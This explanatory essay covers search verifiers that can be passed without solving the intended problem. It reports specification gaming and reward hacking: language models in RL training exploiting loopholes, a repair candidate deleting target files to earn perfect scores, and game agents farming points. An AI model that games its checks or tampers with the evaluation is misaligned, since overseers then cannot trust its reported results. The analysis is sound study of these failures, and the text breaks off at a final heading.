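# Verifiers that a search can satisfy without solving the problem

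## What a verifier is and how a search satisfies it without solving the problem

An automated search looks for a solution by proposing many possible answers, scoring each one and keeping those that score well. Engineers use such searches to design lenses and repair software, and researchers use them to train robots, play games and construct mathematical objects. A *candidate* is anything the search proposes and scores, such as a layout, a program, an answer, or a policy (a rule that fixes what a player or robot does in each situation). The *verifier* is the function that scores each candidate, returning either pass or fail or a number. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, writes the verifier as V(x, y), a value between 0 and 1 that measures how well an attempt y solves a problem x. A *check* is a single test inside a verifier.

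The person writing a verifier has an *intended problem* in mind, which is often hard to express in code. In that case, the verifier tests a *proxy*, a measurable property that stands in for solving the problem. For example, passing a suite of twenty tests stands in for "this program works", and distance covered in ten seconds stands in for "this robot can walk". When the proxy doesn't match the intended problem, the verifier makes *false acceptances* (it passes candidates that do not solve the problem) or *false rejections* (it fails candidates that do). A *degenerate solution* is a falsely accepted candidate that passes in a trivial or empty way, such as a program that outputs nothing.

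### The search loop

Most automated searches run some version of one loop: propose candidates, score them, select the best, and vary those to get the next batch.

Best-of-N sampling runs the loop once. It draws N candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score, without varying any of them. Evolutionary search runs the loop many times, each time copying the high scorers, making random changes to the copies and scoring the results. Its verifier is called a fitness function, a measure of which candidates to prefer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, describes writing this function as the researcher's role.

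Reinforcement learning changes where the candidates come from. A policy, which may be a language model, produces a group of attempts, the verifier scores them, and a training step makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely next time. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the equations for one common training algorithm and found a form of natural selection, in which kinds of answer that score above the average become more common and the rest become rarer.

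These methods are similar enough to use the same verifier. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compares several of them on three mathematical problems, including packing 26 circles into a square. Language models wrote the candidate programs. One method sampled repeatedly from the same starting point, and another adjusted the model's weights. A third, Hill Sampling, kept the single best program so far, requested 64 or 512 edits of it, and replaced it whenever an edit scored at least as well. Hill Sampling did best on circle packing, and the methods hardly differed on one of the other problems, but all of them used only the score to decide what to keep.

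### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is *necessary* if every true solution meets it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it is a true solution. A check that tests a necessary condition accepts every true solution but may also accept many false ones. If the condition is sufficient instead, the check accepts only true solutions but may reject some of them.

A verifier for a program that should sort a list of numbers might check that the output is sorted. This condition is necessary, since any working sorter meets it. But an empty list also counts as sorted, because it has no items out of order, so a program that discards its input and returns an empty list passes. An automated repair tool once produced that program. A second check, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, would reject it. Together the two checks are necessary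 and sufficient for any one input. They still don't establish that the program sorts every list, because a verifier can test only a limited number of inputs, and a program could store the correct outputs for just those.

For a search, the two kinds of error are far from equal. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, contrast unit tests, which are small automatic tests of a program's behaviour, with proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows. A proof checker may reject a good proof, for instance by running out of time, but the search can simply generate more proofs until one gets through. False acceptances have no such remedy. The search stops at the first one, or builds on it, and further sampling supplies more of them. (A proof checker's guarantee covers the statement as someone wrote it down formally,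 which may still differ from the statement they meant.)

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

The general worry is older than the technology. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

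*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants. One involves someone intervening in the system, and another involves a second agent with different aims. The other two require only selection on a score. In the *regressional* variant, the score equals the true goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for favourable noise. In the *extremal* variant, the highest scores come from unusual cases where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A lens design that Lehman and colleagues recount fits the extremal variant. An evolutionary search produced an optical system that beat the best earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

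AI researchers settled on their terms later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used the term "reward gaming" and gave each of its small test worlds a performance function, hidden from the learning agent, to measure the intended behaviour separately from the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave the current definition of *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by then. When the objective is a training reward, the usual name is *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses that name, and its theorem on hackable proxies bears on how far anyone can repair a check.

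Krakovna and colleagues point out that a search that finds a loophole has done its job well as an optimiser, and that a better optimiser will find loopholes a poorer one would have missed. A better search therefore needs a better verifier. People first noticed the problem in evolutionary programs, but it also occurs in newer systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 anecdotes, adds 26 cases from across machine learning, including recent ones with large general-purpose models.

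### Why hard problems are the dangerous ones

Suppose a share g of all candidates solves the intended problem, and a share f passes the verifier without solving it. If the verifier never rejects a true solution, the share that passes is f + g, and the false share among the passes is

f / (f + g).

Suppose a problem is hard, so that only one candidate in a million is a solution (g = 0.000001), and a fairly strict verifier wrongly accepts one candidate in a thousand (f = 0.001). The false share is 0.001/0.001001, or 99.9%. With the same f and an easy problem, where g is 0.3, it is about 0.3%. The false share is higher on the hard problem because true solutions are much rarer, not because the verifier is worse.

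A person trying a few candidates by hand would probably not see a false pass. The chance that N independent samples contain at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is about 1% for ten samples, 63% for a thousand and 99.995% for ten thousand. A thousand samples have only a 0.1% chance of containing a true solution.

Nor does a bigger budget rescue the search. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a search that returns one of its passing candidates at random. In the letters used here, the probability that the returned candidate is a true solution is

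g/(f + g) × (1 − (1 − f − g)^N).

The right-hand factor is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The left-hand factor is an upper limit on success that does not depend on N, and for the hard problem above it is 0.1%. Iyengar also shows that the success lost to false acceptances is at most about N times f. When N is small, the verifier therefore behaves almost as if it were perfect, so the small trials people tend to run can miss the effect of false acceptances.

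The argument assumes that f stays up while g falls, which is not always true. A problem whose answer is a forty-digit number is hard to solve and also hard to pass by luck. But Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the real goal. A simple exploit does not become rarer when the real solution gets longer. For example, a program can output an empty list as easily when the sorting problem is hard as when it is easy.

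The few available measurements support this. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a language model needed before the verifier passed one, and had human experts mark a random sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% of the answers false on problems that needed two attempts, 35% at three or four attempts, and 49% at five to eight. Two language models marking the same kind of sample found far fewer errors, at most about 24% in the hardest group. The measured error rate therefore depends a good deal on the marker, but it rose with the number of attempts whether the experts or either model did the marking.

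Stroebl and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models by taking programs that had passed a coding benchmark's original tests and running them against a much larger hidden test suite. Weaker models, for which every problem is harder, had a larger share of programs that failed the hidden tests. Some could not have matched a single attempt by a strong model even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

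### How selection and variation raise the false share

So far we have treated f as a constant. This is correct for best-of-N sampling, where every candidate comes from the same unchanged source, but not for the rest of the loop.

Suppose one of the first thousand candidates is a false pass, such as a program that returns an empty list. An evolutionary search selects it and fills the next batch with slightly edited versions, most of which also return an empty list. If nine in ten of them are also false passes, the fraction of false passes, f, rises from 0.001 to 0.9 in one round.

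In reinforcement learning the change is more gradual. In the simplest model, each training step multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor and lowers the probability of failing answers to compensate. False passes therefore remain 1,000 times as common as true ones as both increase, until the policy produces only passing answers. At that point g is about 0.001, a thousand times its starting value, and f is about 0.999, so almost every answer is a false pass.

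The ratio f/(f + g) can also change during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this ratio, which they call the *hacked share*, for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. They find that two effects change it. First, false passes influence each training step in proportion to their share of all passes. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may favour false passes even more, or may work against them. The hacked share grows when the sum of the two effects is positive. The first effect strengthens as the share grows, but the second can counteract it, so runaway growth is possible but not certain.

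In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier during training, marking which criteria each answer met, and a stronger panel of judges reviewed its marks. Among criteria newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the share credited incorrectly rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. A better verifier reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

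The starting value of f is a poor predictor of when loophole use will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and noted the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used one. Some models that seldom used the loophole at first reached that point sooner than models that used it more often. The order of the training problems, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing.

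Rad and colleagues show that random verifier errors mostly slow learning down. As long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones, training still moves towards the correct ones, and runs on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards behaved as predicted. A loophole differs from random error because it lets the same kind of wrong answer through every time, rather than occasionally letting through wrong answers of every kind.

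*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses a verifier that accepts the correct answer and certain planted wrong ones. The experiment varies how many problems share the same wrong answer while holding the overall rate of false acceptance fixed. Training suppressed wrong answers that were accepted on few problems and amplified those accepted on many. A degenerate solution, such as the empty output, is among the most widely shared wrong answers possible.

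### Where the gap can lie

A verifier can fail to match the intended problem in the property it tests, in how its code computes that property, or in the environment where the evaluation runs. The distinction matters mainly because each kind of mismatch needs a different fix.

A gap in the property means that the code correctly tests a condition that is too weak. The empty list and the 20-metre lens are both examples, and adding a condition fixes them. Most of the cases in the following sections have this kind of gap: a subgoal (an intermediate target with its own check) in circle packing that an ordinary grid meets, points for intermediate steps in games, a puzzle checker that accepts a list of answers instead of a rule, and room and poster layouts that satisfy many separate checks.

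A verifier has a gap in its computation when its condition is right but its arithmetic or sampling allows candidates to pass without meeting that condition. Lehman and colleagues recount a 1997 search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low forces. The search almost immediately found controllers with near-perfect scores. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero, which the simulation scored as a perfectly gentle stop. After seeing candidates exploit their verifier for a problem about sets of whole numbers, Beck and colleagues added several checks, including a limit on the size of the numbers to keep the calculation safe. The clearest cases are in mathematical constructions, where the code tolerates rounding errors or tests conditions only at sampled points. Closely related problems include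 faulty physics in robot simulations and loose output comparisons in searches for faster programs.

A gap in the surroundings lets a candidate affect the files, clock or memory that the verdict depends on. In one program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the verifier compared each candidate's output with target files on disk. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores. Adding conditions on the output would not have helped, because the verifier had nothing left to compare the output with. Program repair and the timing of faster programs show this gap best because the candidate is a running program, often on the same machine as the code that scores it.

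## Circle packing: subgoal checks that an ordinary grid passes

Circle packing is an unusual case because its main verifier is a good one. The task is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, writes out the conditions. Every circle, with centre (x, y) and radius r, must lie inside the square:

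r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r.

The centres of any two circles i and j must be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii:

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)².

A few lines of code can test all this and add up the radii. Apart from rounding errors, any candidate that passes with a high sum is a good packing. Problems arise when a search adds weaker checks to guide it towards that sum.

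The best listed result is about 2.635. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, reached that figure, compared with 2.634 for the best human result. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026), another evolutionary framework, reports 2.635896, and Sander's search matched the record for 26 circles or came within a millionth of it.

Listed records aren't always a good yardstick. Sander also beat the records for ten larger cases, between 101 and 114 circles, but the simple starting solver had already beaten all ten before the language model changed anything. The old record for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, so it can't have been the best possible, since adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would beat it. For 26 circles, though, several separate searches have reached almost the same value, so 2.635 is a reasonable stand-in for the best possible.

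### How Bidirectional Evolutionary Search works

The sum of the radii measures how good a packing is but gives no hint about how to improve it. Guowei Xu and colleagues at Harvard and MIT introduced Bidirectional Evolutionary Search (BES) to provide such hints, in the May 2026 paper *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*. The forward half is an ordinary evolutionary search, in which a language model edits and recombines candidates. In the backward half, a language model splits the goal into subgoals and can split those again, which gives a tree with the original problem at its root. For packing, the candidates are Python programs that output a layout. For each subgoal, the model writes a Python expression that scores a candidate between 0 and 1.

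BES combines these scores from the bottom of the tree upwards. For a candidate n and a goal g,

s(n, g) = α × V_g(n) + (1 − α) × (mean score of n on the subgoals of g).

V_g is the verifier for the goal itself, and α sets its weight relative to the subgoals. A goal with no subgoals scores V_g. If a candidate fully satisfies a goal (V_g = 1), it scores 1 on that goal and BES skips the subgoals beneath it. The candidate's overall score is its score at the root. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for packing, which gives the subgoals 70% of the weight until a candidate fully satisfies the root.

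BES picks a parent with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the candidate's overall score and τ is a "temperature" that falls during the run. The choice is fairly even when τ is high, and small differences in score affect it much more as τ falls. In the packing runs, 80% of steps extended a single parent, 5% deleted something from one, and 15% combined two parents. BES scores a pair by taking the better of the two parents' results on each goal, so it favours pairs that cover different subgoals.

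If five generations pass without improvement in the sum of the radii, BES picks a subgoal at the bottom of the tree that no program in its archive fully satisfies and prompts the model to split it into new subgoals.

The first version of the paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this to help. If a problem has five subgoals and a random candidate meets each one independently with probability 0.1, only one candidate in 100,000 meets all five. But after 44 candidates, there is a 95% chance that each subgoal has been met by at least one of them, and the search can then try to combine those partial successes. In general, if there are m subgoals, each met with probability p, a search without subgoal signals needs about 1/p^m candidates to find one that meets them all. It takes on the order of (1/p) log(m/δ) candidates for each subgoal to be met at least once with probability 1 − δ.

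The argument assumes that every true solution meets every subgoal, but the method doesn't guarantee this. A language model can write a check for a property that sounds desirable but that the best solutions lack.

### Results on packing and logic puzzles

Xu and colleagues built BES on top of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source framework, and compared it with ShinkaEvolve alone and with two other frameworks, OpenEvolve and GEPA. With GPT-5, each run had 100 generations and $50 of model usage. They later repeated the comparison with two open-weight models. Each entry below gives the mean sum of radii over three runs, with the best run in brackets.

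| Framework | GPT-5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.418 (2.541) | 2.534 (2.541) | 2.526 (2.542) |
| GEPA | 2.537 (2.541) | 2.541 (2.541) | 2.499 (2.541) |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.478 (2.565) | 2.558 (2.595) | 2.458 (2.536) |
| ShinkaEvolve with BES | 2.623 (2.632) | 2.617 (2.623) | 2.565 (2.600) |

BES beat its base framework with all three models, by 0.145 with GPT-5 and by less with the others. Its lead over the rival frameworks is less certain, because their results vary a lot between sets of runs. The first version of the paper took its comparison figures from another project, SkyDiscover. In those figures, GEPA's average with GPT-5 was 2.613, only 0.010 behind BES.

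It is also hard to know how much of the gain comes from the subgoals, since BES adds both subgoals and new ways of recombining programs. The first version of the paper includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. It uses logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth (knights) and who always lies (knaves). Training on examples found by BES worked less well when either the recombination steps or a separate reweighting of answers during training was removed. Both reduced versions still beat two standard training methods, but both kept the subgoals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the subgoals' effect.

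A search can also get a good result on this problem without subgoals, as Sander's did. It gave the model the verified sums and a history of earlier ideas, and kept a new solver only if the total improved. Sander used a different model from Xu and colleagues, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

### A grid that passes both checks

The following example is constructed, not taken from a BES run. Suppose the language model proposes two subgoals for the packing problem:

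- The layout is symmetric about a diagonal of the square.
- The average position of the centres (the centroid) is within 0.01 of the middle of the square in each coordinate.

Both checks sound sensible, since many good arrangements in geometry are symmetric and a lopsided layout probably wastes space somewhere. They also appeal to people and models who need a check quickly, partly because they are easy to write in Python.

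One of the simplest packings to try is a 5×5 grid of circles of radius 0.1, with centres at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in each direction. The circles touch their neighbours and the walls, and their radii add up to 2.5. The task requires a 26th circle, which can go in the gap at (0.4, 0.4), between four of the others. The nearest centres are 0.1 × √2, or about 0.1414, away. Subtracting their radius of 0.1 leaves a radius of 0.0414 for the new circle, which brings the total to 2.5414.

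This layout is exactly symmetric about the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because swapping the x and y coordinates maps the grid onto itself and the extra circle is on the diagonal. The average centre is also within 0.004 of the middle in each coordinate. The 26 x-coordinates add up to 12.5 + 0.4 = 12.9, which gives a mean of 0.4962, and the y-coordinates have the same mean. The layout therefore passes both checks, though its sum of radii is 3.6% below the best listed result.

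The centroid check is especially weak. With 26 circles, moving one barely shifts the centroid, and any layout that spreads its circles fairly evenly will pass or come close. The check also ignores the radii, whose sum is the only thing the task asks the search to maximise. If every circle in the grid layout shrinks to a radius of 0.01, the sum drops to 0.26 and the square is almost empty, but the layout still passes both checks.

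Some of the published results match the grid's sum, which is 2.541 to three decimals. With GPT-5, the best runs of both OpenEvolve and GEPA reached 2.541, and all three of GEPA's runs with GLM-5.2 ended there too. Across the three models, five of the six best results for these two frameworks are 2.541 and the sixth is 2.542. At least one of the 2.541 results is probably the grid, but the table gives only sums, and a different packing could have the same sum, so confirming it would require the circles' coordinates. Even if these programs did output the grid, subgoal checks were not the cause, because neither framework used BES.

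The BES runs clearly got past 2.541. One reason may be that the prompts told the model the best arrangement "may involve heterogeneous or variable-sized elements", which points away from a grid of equal circles. The best program for this task started from a mixture of layouts, including hexagonal rows, rings along the edges and concentric pentagons, and then adjusted the centres and radii together.

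### How the subgoals reverse the ranking

To see what the two checks would do to a search, compare the grid with an irregular packing whose radii add up to 2.60. The irregular packing is better, and it passes the centroid check but not the symmetry check. BES needs a root score between 0 and 1, so assume that this is the sum divided by 2.635, with a maximum of 1. Assume also that each check gives either 0 or 1. With α = 0.3, the grid scores

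0.3 × 0.964 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.989,

and the irregular packing scores

0.3 × 0.987 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.646.

| Packing | Sum of radii | Root score | Symmetry | Centroid | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid plus one circle | 2.5414 | 0.964 | pass | pass | 0.989 |
| Same centres, all radii 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.099 | pass | pass | 0.730 |
| Irregular packing | 2.60 | 0.987 | fail | pass | 0.646 |

The best of the three packings comes last, below a square that is almost empty.

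The reason is the scale of the two terms. The whole distance between the grid and the best listed packing is about 0.036 of root score, and α reduces that to about 0.011. Failing one of two subgoals costs 0.35, roughly 33 times as much. In general, if the better packing leads by d in root score and trails by D in its average subgoal score, the ranking reverses whenever

(1 − α) × D > α × d.

Here d is 0.022 and D is 0.5, so the irregular packing scores higher only if α is above about 0.957. Adding more subgoals reduces the weight of the symmetry check, but even if it were one of a hundred and the irregular packing passed the other 99, the grid would still score slightly higher.

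The effect on the choice of parents depends on the temperature, τ. The odds of picking the grid over the irregular packing are exp(0.3433/τ) to 1, where 0.3433 is the difference between their scores. Xu and colleagues lowered τ from 0.30 to 0.05 on a programming task, though the packing temperatures may have been different. The odds in favour of the grid are about 3 to 1 at 0.30 and about 960 to 1 at 0.05. If BES had used the root score alone, the odds would have favoured the irregular packing, by about 1.08 to 1 at 0.30 and 1.56 to 1 at 0.05.

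An archive usually holds many programs, which makes the early damage milder and the late damage easier to see. Suppose one program produces the grid and 99 others produce irregular packings as good as the one above. BES picks the grid as a parent about 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.30, but about 91% of the time at 0.05, even though every other program in the archive is better. The first version of BES adds 0.1 to the score of any candidate not yet used as a parent. If an irregular packing gets this bonus and the grid doesn't, the odds of picking the grid over that packing at 0.05 fall from 960 to 1 to about 130 to 1.

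Choosing parents in pairs has the same bias. The grid and the irregular packing together score 0.996, because the pair gets credit for the grid's symmetry and the irregular packing's larger sum. Two asymmetric irregular packings, each with a sum of 2.60, score only 0.646 as a pair. A step that combines two parents will therefore tend to include the grid, even though the useful ideas may all be in the irregular packings.

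The rule about fully satisfied goals helps only once the search has matched the best listed result. A packing with a sum of 2.635 gets a root score of 1, so its overall score is also 1 even though it fails the symmetry check. A packing with a sum of 2.634 that fails the same check scores 0.650.

The rule makes things worse lower in the tree because, when the search gets stuck, BES splits only subgoals that no program in the archive has fully satisfied. Once the grid is in the archive, both checks count as solved. In the published pseudocode, this leaves no subgoal to split, and no step removes or rewrites an old one. Without the grid, the symmetry check might have stayed unsolved, and the model might eventually have replaced its influence with that of a more specific subgoal.

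A search stuck on a naive baseline such as the grid would be expected to go five generations without improvement. Adding a new check at that point helps only if the grid fails it. This is easy to test before the search uses the check, as the later section on redesigning checks explains.

### What bad subgoals cost when the final check is sound

BES doesn't use the subgoal scores to choose its final answer. At the end of a run, it returns the finished candidate with the highest score from the original verifier (for packing, the one with the largest sum). If the irregular packing is in the archive, it beats the grid at that point, regardless of their earlier scores on the symmetry check.

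Bad subgoals therefore waste search steps. In a run of 100 generations, a search that uses most of its later steps to edit the grid has fewer left for improving the better packings. It may never find the packing that those steps would have produced, and the final verifier can only select from the candidates it is given.

The odds above probably overstate the damage to a real packing run, though the loss is hard to estimate in general. The candidates are programs, and a language model can rewrite a program that outputs a grid into one that outputs something completely different. A parent with a poor packing may also contain a good optimisation routine. The odds would be more accurate for a search that makes small changes to the coordinates themselves.

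A search signal also doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. *Squeeze Evolve* reached its score of 2.635896 without running the candidate programs during the search. It chose which programs to keep working on using the models' confidence in what they had written, which correlated only weakly with the sum of the radii. At the end it drew a sample of 128 programs, again favouring confident ones, and reported the highest actual score. The weak signal was enough because programs with higher confidence tended to score better. In the grid example, the symmetry check favours worse packings among the best candidates, and its weighting makes it stronger than the signal that favours better ones.

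Some of the subgoals that Xu and colleagues did use are just as loose as the invented ones. In one of their tasks, a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia several times. BES splits each question into smaller ones, and counts a smaller question as covered if the model has sent a search query with a similar enough meaning. A separate program measures this by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them, and a similarity of 0.6 or more counts as a match. A smaller question can therefore count as covered even if the model never found the answer.

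In the worked example, the question was "What is the record label of the artist who originally recorded Back to Bedlam?", and the subgoals were to identify the artist and then the label. One attempt ended with a wrong answer and scored 0.3. For this task α was 0.7, so if a wrong answer gets 0 at the root, 0.3 is the highest score it can get, and by the formula the attempt had passed both subgoal checks despite the wrong answer.

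The subgoal credit was useful in this case. The attempt that received it had found that both Custard Records and Atlantic Records were involved, and BES moved that reasoning into another attempt, which then gave the correct answer, Custard Records. The check on the final answer prevented the search from accepting the first attempt as it was.

The knights-and-knaves puzzles had a similar setup. The prompt suggested one subgoal for each person, then finer ones such as assuming the opposite role and looking for a contradiction. For each subgoal, the model wrote a "lightweight syntactic verifier", which checks the form of the text. Such a check can detect whether an attempt contains a step that looks like a contradiction argument, but probably not whether the contradiction is real. Again, a separate rule compared the final list of knights and knaves with the true one.

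### When the model writes the main verifier too

This protection disappears without a sound verifier at the root. When a task doesn't come with one, BES has the language model write the root check as well. The search still returns the candidate with the highest root score, but that score now has the same weaknesses as the subgoal checks, so a degenerate solution can become the final answer instead of just a bad parent for later candidates.

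Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations. They say that BES needs an objective reward signal, that they have not tried it on tasks where one is hard to get, such as academic writing, and that weak models may not be able to split problems into meaningful subgoals. But a strong model could easily propose the symmetry check too, because the check seems reasonable until someone tests it on an ordinary grid.

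Model-written checks can pass many wrong answers, as competition mathematics shows. Xu and colleagues tested BES on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They asked the model to write Python checks on the answer, such as its parity (odd or even), divisibility, bounds or digits. Suppose the model works out that an answer must be even, divisible by 3 and less than 600. Then 100 of the 1,000 possible answers pass, and at least 99 of those are wrong. All 100 get the same full score, so the score cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

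Such checks can still be useful. If a model gets a problem right 5% of the time, and one in ten of its wrong answers passes, then 5% of its attempts are correct and pass, while 9.5% are wrong but pass. A passing attempt picked at random is therefore correct about 34% of the time, compared with 5% without the check. More attempts won't raise the 34%, for the reason given in the previous section.

This calculation assumes that the checks are correct and that wrong answers pass them by luck. A model that writes both the solutions and the checks may make the same mistake in both. Suppose a problem asks for the number of pairs of people in a group of ten, which is 45, and the model misreads it as asking for ordered pairs, which gives 90. It may then write a check that the answer is even, which is true for ordered pairs because every pair appears twice. This check accepts 90 and rejects 45. If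 most of the model's attempts misread the problem this way, a longer search will produce more answers of 90, and the occasional correct attempt will fail the check.

The programming task has a similar weakness. For each subgoal, the model supplies both a piece of code to run and the value it should produce. If the model gets that value wrong, the check rejects correct programs and accepts programs that make the same mistake.

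## Games and simulated robots: rewards for intermediate steps

In the packing search, a bad subgoal could waste steps, but the search still chose the winning candidate by the sum of the radii. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't keep intermediate goals separate from the final score. The designer adds rewards for intermediate steps, called *shaping rewards*, to the reward for reaching the goal, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. If a policy can collect the shaping rewards repeatedly, it may get the highest total by never reaching the goal.

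### Why designers reward intermediate steps

A program that learns by trial and error needs to succeed occasionally, but in the dungeon game NetHack it would almost never win. To win, a player must work through about 50 levels of monsters and traps, retrieve an amulet and get out again. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player who dies starts again in a new dungeon. Dharna and colleagues point out that a program can easily detect a win, but wins are too rare to learn from. With a reward for winning alone, almost every policy would score zero, so the scores would give the learning algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

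Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's own score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. The score is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for skill. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that winning games by humans average 6.98 million points, but a player can win with as few as 12,200. Some experts deliberately try to win with as few points as possible, so a good player doesn't always have a high score.

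The 2021 challenge ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the order depended on median score. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed weak monsters. Staying on those levels protected weak characters but left them short of food, which Hambro and colleagues think contributed to the many deaths that followed fainting from hunger. Other high-scoring agents quit once they had enough points. The best entry had a median score of 5,300, only just above a beginner's.

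Dharna and colleagues describe the camping as something the agents learned, which is probably only partly true. The top three entries were hand-written programs, and the best entry with a neural network also used hand-written rules to choose between skills. So some of the gaming must have come from the teams, who could see the leaderboard and adjust their programs to it. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests might rank agents by the achievements they reach on the way to a win. An agent can't gain by repeating an achievement that counts only once, but it could still pursue the easy ones and neglect the rest.

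### A boat race and a StarCraft battle

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game by researchers who assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to return just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

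OpenAI suggested several repairs, including imitating human players, asking people to judge the agent's runs, and having the agent learn from many racing games that the goal is usually to finish. OpenAI's account includes no test of these repairs on this game. Dharna and colleagues add that the exploit depended on the map as well as the reward. With no lagoon, or with targets placed slightly differently, the boat would probably not have circled, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the scoring rule alone.

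A similar loop appeared in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The default reward gives points for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning the battle. Some enemies have a shield as well as health. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight version of the benchmark, explains that attackers must reduce the shield to zero before they can reduce the unit's health, and that the shield grows back after a period without damage.

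Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents damaged an enemy's shield, waited for it to recover, and damaged it again, even when they could have killed the unit. If an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 health points, killing it immediately gives 150 points of damage. Stripping the shield ten times and killing the unit right after the tenth gives 600.

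The designers patched this exploit. The benchmark also offers a setting that rewards only the outcome, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. That setting removes the incentive for shield farming, but it makes learning difficult again because wins are rare.

### A robot arm that flipped the block

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. When the arm earned a reward only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack the bricks.

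Popov and colleagues then added rewards for the stages in between. At each step, the arm earned 0.125 if its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 if that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked. With these rewards, the arm learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. It learned the full task only when they added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

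Several earlier designs went wrong. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm isn't touching the brick. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the height of the brick. They suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick.

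In another failure, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Under the published reward values, an arm that keeps hold of the brick receives 0.25 per step. If it tries to stack, succeeds with probability q, and receives nothing after a failure, it averages about q per step afterward. Trying therefore yields more reward only if q is above 0.25. A skilled arm would receive four times as much by stacking, but early in training the arm fails too often to learn this.

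Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of this reward design. They started each attempt partway through the task, in a position taken from a run by a controller that could already do it. Some attempts therefore began with the brick almost in place, so the arm could reach the goal by luck. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough, with about a million steps of training. However, this method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task.

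### A bicycle that rode in circles

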